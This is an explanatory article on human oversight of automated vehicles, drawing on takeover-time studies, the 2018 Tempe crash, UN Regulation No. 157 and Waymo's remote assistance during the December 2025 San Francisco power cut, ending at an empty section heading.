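# Human oversight of automated driving: checking the decision logic before approval or intervening in real time

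## What is there to oversee in an automated vehicle, and when can a person do it?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Engineers call the hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS) if together they can perform the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. Human oversight of an ADS means that people can notice when it drives badly, or is about to, and do something about it. They can try to do this before the vehicle reaches the road, while it drives, or after something has gone wrong. Regulators, manufacturers and researchers disagree about how much people can achieve at each stage, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens inside the vehicle between a hazard coming into view and the brakes coming on.

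### One decision, from sensor to brake

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, divides driving into three layers. Strategic decisions are about whether, when and where to travel. Tactical decisions are about manoeuvres, such as when to overtake or change lane. Operational decisions are the small, continual corrections of steering and speed. An automated driving system (ADS) takes over the tactical and operational layers, which SAE calls the dynamic driving task. A passenger or fleet operator still chooses the destination.

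*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum (an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD), further divides the dynamic driving task into perception, planning and control. A single decision can illustrate how these fit together. A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, with a cyclist ahead and, beyond the cyclist, a delivery van parked half in the lane.

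Software turns raw readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a world model, the vehicle's internal picture of the road. This model might include the car's position in its lane, an object labelled "cyclist" with its speed, and a stationary object labelled "van". The software then predicts where each object will probably go. Because the cyclist has to get round the van, it should predict that she will swing out into the car's path within a few seconds.

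The decision logic, also called the planner, uses that picture to select a manoeuvre, in this case either passing the cyclist now or holding back until she has cleared the van. It then computes a path, which is a line along the road with a speed for each point on it. The control software converts the path into steering and braking commands and keeps adjusting them as the car responds. A moment later, the whole sequence runs again with new readings, and the planner may choose a different manoeuvre.

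Any of these steps can go wrong. If the perception software labels the cyclist as street furniture, the decision logic can work as intended and the car will still hit her. If the software labels her correctly but predicts that she will ride straight on into the back of the van, the result may be the same. The fault lies in the decision logic only when the perception and prediction are both sound and the planner still chooses to overtake. In all three cases, a person in the front seat sees the same thing, a car that isn't slowing down. Anyone who proposes to oversee "the vehicle's decisions" therefore has to specify which step they mean, and checking one step leaves the others unchecked.

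They also have to specify how finely they divide driving into decisions. Suppose the planner renews its path ten times a second. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 1.4 metres between one decision and the next. Nobody could approve all 36,000 decisions in an hour one by one, but that figure somewhat overstates the problem, because most of those decisions repeat the one before. Holding back behind the cyclist for four seconds takes forty planning cycles, but a person would see it as one decision. A person has minutes to think about a route, perhaps a few seconds to think about a manoeuvre, and no time to think about a sudden braking command.

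### Who must act when the system cannot cope?

SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The levels make more sense as a description of who must act when the system meets something it cannot handle, though people often read them as a scale of how capable the car is.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches for hazards and supervises the system the whole time. If the system fails to handle something, the driver must take over immediately. The system may give no warning, because it can fail to detect what it is failing to handle. A driver who looks at her phone instead of supervising is still the driver in SAE's terms, because the levels describe the role the design gives a person, regardless of how well she performs it. A Level 2 system isn't strictly an automated driving system (ADS), because it performs only part of the driving task.

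At Level 3, the ADS performs the entire driving task, and the person in the driver's seat becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user. She need not watch the road, but she must respond to an obvious vehicle fault or a takeover request, which is the ADS's signal to resume driving. SAE expects the ADS to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request; whether that is long enough has to be tested in experiments with drivers. Under the standard, if she never responds, a separate function may stop the car in its current path. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they are still Level 3 because they cannot be relied on to do so every time.

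At Level 4, SAE requires the ADS to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without anyone's help. The manoeuvre that gets the vehicle there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons assistance. In worse conditions, the vehicle may simply stop in its lane. A car stopped in live traffic is still at risk, and SAE says only that the stop reduces the risk of a crash. Anyone on board is a passenger and may ask the ADS to disengage, but the ADS may be designed to delay granting the request.

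Level 3 and Level 4 systems can drive themselves only inside their operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which their makers designed them. One ODD might be traffic jams on motorways, and another might be the mapped streets of a single city. When a Level 3 system approaches the edge of its ODD, it issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system may offer control to a willing passenger if the vehicle has a steering wheel, and otherwise performs its own fallback. A Level 5 system would have no ODD limit.

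The manufacturer chooses the ODD and assigns the level. SAE acknowledges that no one can determine the level by watching the car, because it depends on what the designers intended the person to do. So "Level 4" on its own is not evidence of safety. The newest edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes itself as a taxonomy and "not a safety standard". It also provides plainer labels, but warns that they do not replace the definitions. Under these labels, a human must drive at Level 3 after an alert or an evident malfunction, while at Level 4 human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

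Level 3, the middle of this range, is becoming less common in 2026. According to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a Russian newspaper's guide to the levels, Honda was the first to sell a Level 3 car, in 2021, and Waymo was the first to offer a Level 4 taxi service, in 2020; there was no Level 5 system as of early 2026. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW has decided to discontinue its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series, and the consultancy expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models. It attributes this to a price of €6,000 to €7,000, few places to use the feature and weak demand. These reasons are commercial, so the withdrawals don't prove that drivers cannot take over when asked, and other carmakers still say they intend to build Level 3 cars. For now, though, people who buy or hail an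 automated vehicle will mostly find either that a driver must supervise continuously or that nobody in the vehicle has any duty to act.

### Before, during and afterwards

When nobody in the vehicle has a duty to act, oversight has to happen elsewhere or at another time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) distinguish oversight at design time, run time and inspection time, a division taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. For vehicles, these mean oversight before, during and after use.

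Before an automated vehicle is used, people specify how it must behave, check it against those requirements and decide whether to approve it. Verification means checking whether the system meets a requirement, while validation means checking whether the requirement is the right one. Suppose the vehicle must give way to any pedestrian on a marked crossing. Engineers might verify that the decision logic complies in every situation this requirement covers and still learn nothing about people who cross elsewhere. Someone has to notice that gap by thinking about how people use streets, because further verification against the same requirement won't reveal it. In automated driving, ex-ante verification means verifying the decision logic before approval, ideally against formal behavioural rules, which are requirements precise enough for a computer to decide whether the vehicle met them.

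For human driving, as the International Transport Forum points out, authorities or manufacturers certify the vehicle against technical standards, and examiners separately license the driver. An ADS doesn't fit neatly into either check, because the vehicle has become the driver. People also normally expect little of a check beforehand, since a licence certifies basic competence but doesn't guarantee safe driving. Much of the remaining assurance comes from liability and traffic enforcement. The threat of a fine or a lost licence can't deter an ADS, so either the check beforehand must establish more than a driving test does, or something else must provide the missing assurance.

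The Forum wants evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real traffic together, because each has a weakness. A simulation inherits the errors of its model. Road testing, even over billions of kilometres, may never produce the rare event that matters. If the test scenarios are fixed and known, manufacturers can tune a vehicle to pass them, so the Forum recommends randomising and updating the scenarios. The Forum also questions what an approval covers once a vehicle changes. Its most extreme example is learning software that keeps rewriting itself after certification, but an ordinary software update or a new lidar unit can also leave a vehicle different from the one the authority certified.

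Most people picture human oversight as a person watching a system in use, ready to step in. Writers use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely for this kind of oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a test to separate them. A human is in the loop if the system can produce no decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system goes ahead by default but the person can stop, change or override it. The paper compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, if a computer acts only once someone approves, that person is in the loop. If the person instead has a limited time to object, after which the computer acts anyway, they are on the loop. In a vehicle, this second arrangement means that silence counts as consent, and the time to object may be shorter than a blink.

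The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another, as Baum and Laux illustrate with a vehicle. If the car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, she is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route around a traffic jam and she can overrule the choice, she is on the loop for routing. She has no meaningful real-time role in emergency braking, because the braking is over before she could correct it. But she may have set the brake's sensitivity beforehand, within legal limits, and Baum and Laux count that as being on the loop too, in a form they call anticipatory. They require that people be able to revise the setting in light of how the system behaves, since a choice that nobody can revisit is only a design decision.

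Some of the people involved while an automated vehicle is in use work remotely. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium that has published guidance on training remote assistants, describes remote assistance as important to operating Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

After an incident, people can investigate, recall vehicles, or suspend a service. In 2018, a vehicle on a test drive struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road, and the US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019. Such a review comes too late to help the victim, but it can make the whole fleet safer. The vehicles share software, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them, and the same repair can be applied to each. The Forum wants authorities to require reports of incidents and of test drives in which the ADS disengaged. It also sees value in learning from near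 misses, which don't injure anyone.

A person can change the particular decision that is about to hurt someone only during use. Before and afterwards, people act on the way the vehicle makes decisions in general. To intervene usefully during use, a person must meet certain conditions. Faas and colleagues, who studied people overseeing the automated grading of student tests, cite four from Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise when to, self-control (which rules out an overseer who is exhausted or drunk), and the will to do the job properly. A Level 2 driver behind the cyclist has the power, because she has a brake pedal, but she mostly lacks the knowledge. She can see the street but not the world model, or at best she sees a simplified drawing of it on a screen. Her first sign that the software has mislabelled the cyclist is that the car fails to slow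 where she would have slowed, and the car travels about 14 metres in every second she spends making sure.

An engineer who checks the decision logic before approval has no such time pressure. She can spend a week studying a tenth of a second of driving, and she can examine the planner's inputs as well as its outputs. But she has never seen this street, so she has to anticipate cyclists and parked vans. The Forum considers it impossible to exclude every risk beforehand because road traffic is so complicated. An investigator who arrives afterwards knows about the cyclist and the van, but can only help in future cases. Which of these stages can oversight rely on when the vehicle makes decisions many times a second?

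## Can a person in the vehicle intervene in time?

Whether a person at the wheel has time to prevent a crash that is about to happen is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### A time budget, for illustration

Suppose, using round numbers rather than measurements of a real car, that a planner produces ten plans a second, or 36,000 an hour, and a person needs only one second to approve each. She would take ten hours to review one hour of driving. Training her or improving her display wouldn't close a gap of that size.

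Someone who only vetoes plans lets nearly all of them through and stops the few bad ones. The 36,000 plans don't make this impossible, because a bad manoeuvre usually unfolds over seconds, but the distance the car travels before she can stop it may. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and she needs 2.5 seconds to take over. In that time the car covers 75 metres and the planner produces 25 more plans. If she then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she needs another 64 metres to stop. So she can stop short of a stationary lorry only if her 2.5 seconds begin at least 139 metres away, about 4.6 seconds before the car would hit it. An automatic brake that reacts almost at once needs little more than 64 metres, so if the lorry is first noticed between those two distances, only the automatic brake can stop the car in time.

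The result depends on whether 2.5 seconds is realistic, and on whether that time is measured from an alarm or from when the person notices, without an alarm, that something is wrong.

### How long do drivers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence on how quickly people take over, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself, perhaps reading or playing a game. When an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, the experimenters time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

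Differences in conditions explain some of the spread in takeover times. In comparisons within the same study, drivers who were holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average, and drivers who had already been through one takeover were one second faster the next time. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take control, so a long takeover time may not be the fastest the driver could manage.

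Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control when prompted in non-critical situations. The drivers had been asked either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph, according to *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, an account of the study in the engineering magazine Eureka. The 25.7 seconds doesn't show that anyone would need that long in an emergency. But the drivers who were reading were slower and varied more, so a designer who plans for the average driver will give some of them too little time.

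The averages make drivers look better than they are in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported means exclude people who never reacted. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most studies tested the same person in more than one condition, although on the road the first takeover may be the one that matters. Crashes also come from the slowest responses, such as those of someone asleep, and the meta-analysis has only means and standard deviations. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any time budget as safe.

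Newer work has turned from how long drivers take to how long the system should give them. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and proposed a measure they call the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

The time budget runs from the takeover request until the system reaches its limit. If the driver isn't ready by then, the buffer is negative. Liang and colleagues want a small positive buffer, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Among the experiments they tabulate, the suggested budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experimenters use 7 seconds, but the study that popularized this figure also found that drivers given only 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the situation.

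Some drivers can have a negative buffer even when the average is positive. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver one standard deviation slower than that needs about 6.2 seconds. With a 7-second budget, that driver has less than a second left to act, or about 25 metres at 30 metres a second.

A driver can also take over quickly and still drive badly. Liang and colleagues count a takeover from the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study of Level 3, drivers had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button, and any of these returned control to them. A startled driver can do that while still working out which lane she is in. Several experiments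 in the meta-analysis recorded fast but dangerous responses, with violent braking or steering.

This literature has a larger gap on vetoing. In 486 of the 520 observations that Zhang and colleagues collected, the car issued a takeover request, so drivers didn't have to notice the need to intervene by themselves. Only 34 observations come from drivers who had to react to the road without a request. Those drivers averaged 2.40 seconds, but they knew they were in an experiment, where something was likely to happen soon, whereas someone supervising a good automated car may wait months for an event that requires intervention.

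### Waiting for something to go wrong

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed signals, had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the rare double step. Their detection rate fell within the first half hour. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, occurs even in people who are trying hard.

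Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, built a broader argument on such findings in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but then rely on her to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Mackworth's results suggest that she will watch poorly. Taking over requires skills that she no longer gets to practise, and she becomes less prepared as the automation improves and failures become rarer. The cases left to her are also the ones that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

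One of Bainbridge's points is especially relevant to the 36,000 plans. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or weighs more variables, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. She can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, without the computer's information. Bainbridge had in mind chemical plants and similar processes, where an operator often has minutes to diagnose a problem. A driver usually has less time, but she can see the road for herself, while a plant operator depends on instruments.

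A supervisor can also be alert and still defer to the car. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. A supervisor who sees a cyclist ahead may assume that the car has detected the cyclist, because it has detected every other one that week. The assumption is usually right, which makes the habit hard to break. The European Union's AI Act names this bias and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough, because the causes also lie in the system's design and in how an organisation uses it. The Act leaves type-approved vehicles mostly to their own approval law, but the objection applies equally to drivers. Warning them about the bias also doesn't give them more time to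 intervene.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian, combined these problems. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own developmental ADS to a Volvo. The system was meant to drive a mapped route by itself, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it and intervene in an emergency. This account follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The crash happened just before ten at night, on a dry road with street lighting. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman began to push a bicycle across the road on foot, away from any crossing.

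| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Relabels her, at times as an unknown object and at times as a bicyclist, and never predicts her path correctly | Still looking down |
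| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holds back the brakes | Looks up at the road |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The ADS had more than five seconds to respond, which is a long time for a computer. Its sensors detected that something was there, but the software failed at classification and prediction. Each time it changed the label, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict where she would go. As a result, by the time it identified the danger, braking within its normal limits could no longer prevent the collision.

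Braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but Uber's engineers had designed the system not to brake in an emergency just to soften a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a mechanism the engineers called action suppression, which delayed planned braking for one second so that the car wouldn't brake violently at false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its ADS was driving. For the last 1.2 seconds, the design therefore depended on an operator who, based on the averages above, would need more than twice that long to take over.

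The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car covered somewhat over 100 metres in the 5.6 seconds. A driver who saw the pedestrian at the start, took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 80 metres, assuming that she could make out a person that far off at night. A human could therefore have intervened in Tempe for several seconds before it was too late, but the operator was looking at her phone for nearly all of that time.

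The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the slackening of attention that comes with long, uneventful supervision. It criticised the company for removing the second operator who had previously ridden in its test cars, and for rarely checking on the remaining one although it had the means to do so. One crash can't show how often supervisors fail, but this one shows that a design can depend most on its supervisor when she is least likely to be ready.

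### Ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157

A rule-maker who accepts this can stop requiring the driver to deal with sudden hazards. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems (Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads), largely takes this approach. It requires the system itself to brake or swerve if a collision is imminent, and the driver to take over when the system is about to leave its operational design domain.

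Under the Regulation, the timing of a takeover request, or "transition demand", depends on whether the event that prompts it is planned. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must make the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks that aren't on the map, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. In both cases the system keeps driving while it waits. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it may start at once after a severe failure. The Regulation first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, at which a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds, and now covers speeds up to 130 km/h, at which it travels 361 metres.

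Ten seconds is in the middle of the 5 to 15 that experimenters have suggested, and well above the average takeover time. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took much longer, but her slowness alone would not cause a crash, because the car would stop by itself. Researchers are testing longer periods for sleeping drivers. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study of people woken during an automated drive, the seat raised the driver from a reclined position and the system gave her 30 seconds before the car came to a standstill. Regulation No. 157 doesn't permit drivers to sleep. The system must keep checking that the driver is available, from signs such as blinking, head movement and use of the controls, and must issue a takeover request if she seems unavailable.

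The weakness of this scheme, as the Tempe crash shows, is that a system can request a takeover only for a problem it detects. If the software confidently mistakes a pedestrian for something else, it won't issue a request, and a Level 3 driver, who is allowed to look away from the road, will have no prompt to look up. Giving the driver more time to respond doesn't help with such errors. Someone must establish, before the car is sold, that they are rare enough to accept without a human backstop.

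### Safety drivers and cameras

The case for having a person in the seat is stronger in testing than these failures suggest, because trained safety drivers take over often and quickly. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across all the cases, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Practice and expectation probably explain part of the difference. A safety driver's job is to expect trouble from an unfinished system, and drivers in the experiments who could anticipate the request also responded about half a second faster.

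These figures include only cases in which somebody took over, so they omit errors that the driver missed and that did no harm. The 1,143 cases therefore show that safety drivers do catch errors, and how fast they act when they do, but not what share of errors they catch. The findings also don't carry over easily to someone commuting in their own car, who has had no such training and has nobody checking on them.

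Driver-monitoring cameras are meant to do some of that checking. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, reports that new EU rules that took effect in July 2026 require a camera that watches the driver's face throughout the journey. In the same week, the head of the US road-safety regulator questioned whether driverless cars should need manual controls. These two developments concern different vehicles, although Popa presents them as opposite answers to one question. A camera makes sense only where the driver still has a duty to watch or respond.

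In Tempe, a camera in the car recorded the operator looking away from the road for long periods throughout the trip, but nobody was watching the recording. An alarm that sounded whenever her eyes left the road could have corrected her during the 19 minutes before the pedestrian appeared. After the crash, Uber introduced real-time monitoring of operators' attention and put a second operator back in the car. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, which is a sensible judgement about one company but doesn't show how many crashes such cameras prevent.

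Camera monitoring is also limited to what is visible. It can show that a driver's eyes are on the road rather than on a television show, but not whether she has noticed a cyclist or doubts that the car has. Monitoring is therefore a good remedy for distraction but a much weaker one for automation bias, in which a person looks straight at a hazard and trusts the software to deal with it.

### Should regulators drop Level 3?

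Some people argue that Level 3 should be abandoned because it invites a person to stop paying attention and then relies on her to take over at short notice. The International Transport Forum presents this idea under the heading "Either you drive, or I drive". On this view, a person who must be ready to take over should be driving. Otherwise the car should be able to reach a safe stop by itself every time, which makes it Level 4. Waymo came to a similar view after testing a motorway system that kept a driver on standby. In 2017 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said the company had abandoned the system after cameras filmed employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while the car drove at up to 56 mph.

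However, a Level 3 system built to Regulation No. 157 already does much of what the critics ask. It handles emergencies, gives at least ten seconds' notice in ordinary cases, and tries to stop if the driver doesn't respond. It lacks Level 4's assurance that the fallback will always be good enough. Stopping in a live motorway lane is a poor outcome, which a driver can often prevent by taking over within ten seconds.

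Carmakers that give up Level 3 are mostly selling better Level 2 systems rather than moving their customers to Level 4. Level 2 systems need constant supervision, and the evidence about vigilance suggests this is harder than taking over on request, as Level 3 requires. "Either you drive, or I drive" is a persuasive argument against leaving responsibility unclear, but a regulator who applied it only to Level 3 would still allow Level 2, where supervision is weakest.

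## What can remote staff oversee?

When nobody in a driverless vehicle can take over, the operator usually employs remote staff to help the vehicle. Few people outside the industry knew much about this work until February 2026, when US senator Edward Markey sent seven American operators questions about it. Their replies describe a narrower role than oversight usually implies. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, states that its remote assistants respond only when a vehicle sends a question, and that they don't watch vehicles or have a duty to notice trouble.

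### One request, step by step

Suppose a driverless taxi encounters roadwork cones that leave two possible routes past them. The software detects the cones, but the planner cannot choose between the routes, so the vehicle requests remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when this happens. Waymo's vehicles also request assistance as an additional check when they could proceed without it. Waymo's system assigns each request to an available assistant certified for that kind of question.

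A remote assistant sees more than a driver in the front seat in one respect, because she can see what the vehicle is about to do. Zoox, a robotaxi company, shows her this along with what the vehicle's sensors see and hear. Motional, another robotaxi company, sends its staff a proposed plan and a view from the exterior cameras and sensors. But the assistant joins the scene partway through, and she can't turn her head to look at something the cameras miss.

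Remote staff can respond to a vehicle in only a few ways. They can answer yes or no to a factual question, approve the vehicle's plan, or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. Some questions have nothing to do with driving, such as whether the last passenger left the car dirty.

Companies differ most in what the vehicle does while it waits for remote staff to answer. Motional's vehicles have usually stopped or slowed to a crawl. If nobody answers, an Aurora lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, the car keeps driving while it waits, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person replies. In some situations, though, a Waymo car stands still until someone answers.

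The ADS keeps control throughout. All seven operators say the vehicle checks the advice and can refuse it. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. In Baum and Laux's terms, an assistant is in the loop for a junction crossing if the car needs their confirmation before it crosses. If the software resolves the question first, nobody is in the loop, or on the loop either, because nobody is watching.

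Remote assistance, like the takeover request, misses errors that the vehicle's software doesn't detect, because the vehicle sends no question about them. Remote assistants therefore oversee only the small sample of the vehicle's decisions that its own software selects.

### Remote driving and delay

In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle, so she depends on the connection far more than a remote assistant does. Video takes time to reach her, and her commands take time to travel back. Waymo doesn't use remote driving, but its median one-way delays give a sense of scale, at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Even if the driver reacted instantly, a command from a US centre would arrive about 300 milliseconds after the event that prompted it. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in that time, and about 7 metres in the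 500 milliseconds it would take from a centre abroad.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the operators' replies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote assistance. The table combines the letters with figures the operators later gave the senator's staff.

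| Operator | May staff drive the vehicle remotely? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from an emergency tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
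| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |

Tesla's staff may take direct control only after every other option has failed, and the car must be stopped or nearly stopped when they begin. At 10 mph (16 km/h), a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, which seems tolerable for getting a stranded car out of the way. Waymo built a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road, and says nobody has used it outside training.

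The evidence that the spread in these figures poses a serious risk is weaker for remote assistance than for remote driving, although Markey's office treats it as serious for both. When an assistant takes several seconds to study a row of cones, another tenth of a second of delay hardly matters, provided that the vehicle checks for moving traffic before it acts. A lost connection leaves a remotely driven car without a driver, whereas a car waiting for advice is still driven by its own software, which has to find a safe place to stop if it can't continue.

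### How many vehicles can one person help?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of its assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. There are about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty, although the whole fleet is unlikely to be on the road at once. This ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often the vehicles need help, which all seven operators refused to tell Markey. Waymo called that frequency a trade secret.

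An invented example shows why the frequency matters. Suppose each of 3,000 vehicles sends one request every two hours, and each request occupies an assistant for one minute:

people busy on average = 3,000 vehicles × ½ request an hour × 1/60 hour = 25

With 70 remote assistants on duty, each would be busy a little over a third of the time, and most requests would get an answer at once. Requests at 2.8 times the normal rate would occupy all 70 without a break, and at twenty times the normal rate they would keep 500 people busy. Once the rate exceeds 2.8 times normal, the queue grows. It eventually stops growing because stopped cars waiting for help send no new requests, but by then much of the fleet is blocking the road.

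A small staff can serve a large fleet only as long as vehicles get into difficulty independently of one another. Roadworks or a badly parked lorry might hold up a single car, but a power cut or a flood can leave hundreds of cars needing the same help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes it also asks a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

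Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm requests began to rise far above their usual volume. Some cars stood at dark junctions, waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

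Several accounts have counted those stops as vehicles, although one car could stop several times. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were there. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. In more than 96 per cent of all the stops, the car then drove on by itself.

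A surge in requests could explain what happened, but Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, so only a rough check is possible. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a minute of an assistant's time, the work spread over eleven hours would have kept fewer than 11 people busy. Seventy assistants could have handled that easily. But if half of the crossings fell within a single hour, they would have needed 58 people, on top of those needed for the rest of the fleet. Waymo's account is therefore plausible if the requests came in a short burst, each took much longer than a minute, or only some of the assistants were certified for this type of question, but outsiders can't tell which of these applied.

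Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith speculated about other causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The connection might have failed, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion the assistants made. He also suspected that Waymo managed the queue poorly, a problem he has seen across the industry. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered, and a system that treats each car separately may get that order wrong. Waymo's later statements confirm the backlog, which makes a total loss of connection unlikely, but they don't show how well the company managed the queue. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

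Besides the traffic jams, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

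Smith also argues that a car has not reached a minimal risk condition by itself, as SAE's Level 4 requires, if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not and waits there for advice. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label for such a car. SAE's definition leaves room to disagree because it accepts a stop in the lane in some circumstances, and Smith has been pressing for a stricter minimum. His argument conflicts with some operators' claim that remote assistance is merely an extra.

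Waymo has since set up alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there the reason the lights are out, so they can make more decisions without a person and send fewer requests.

### A wrong answer in Austin

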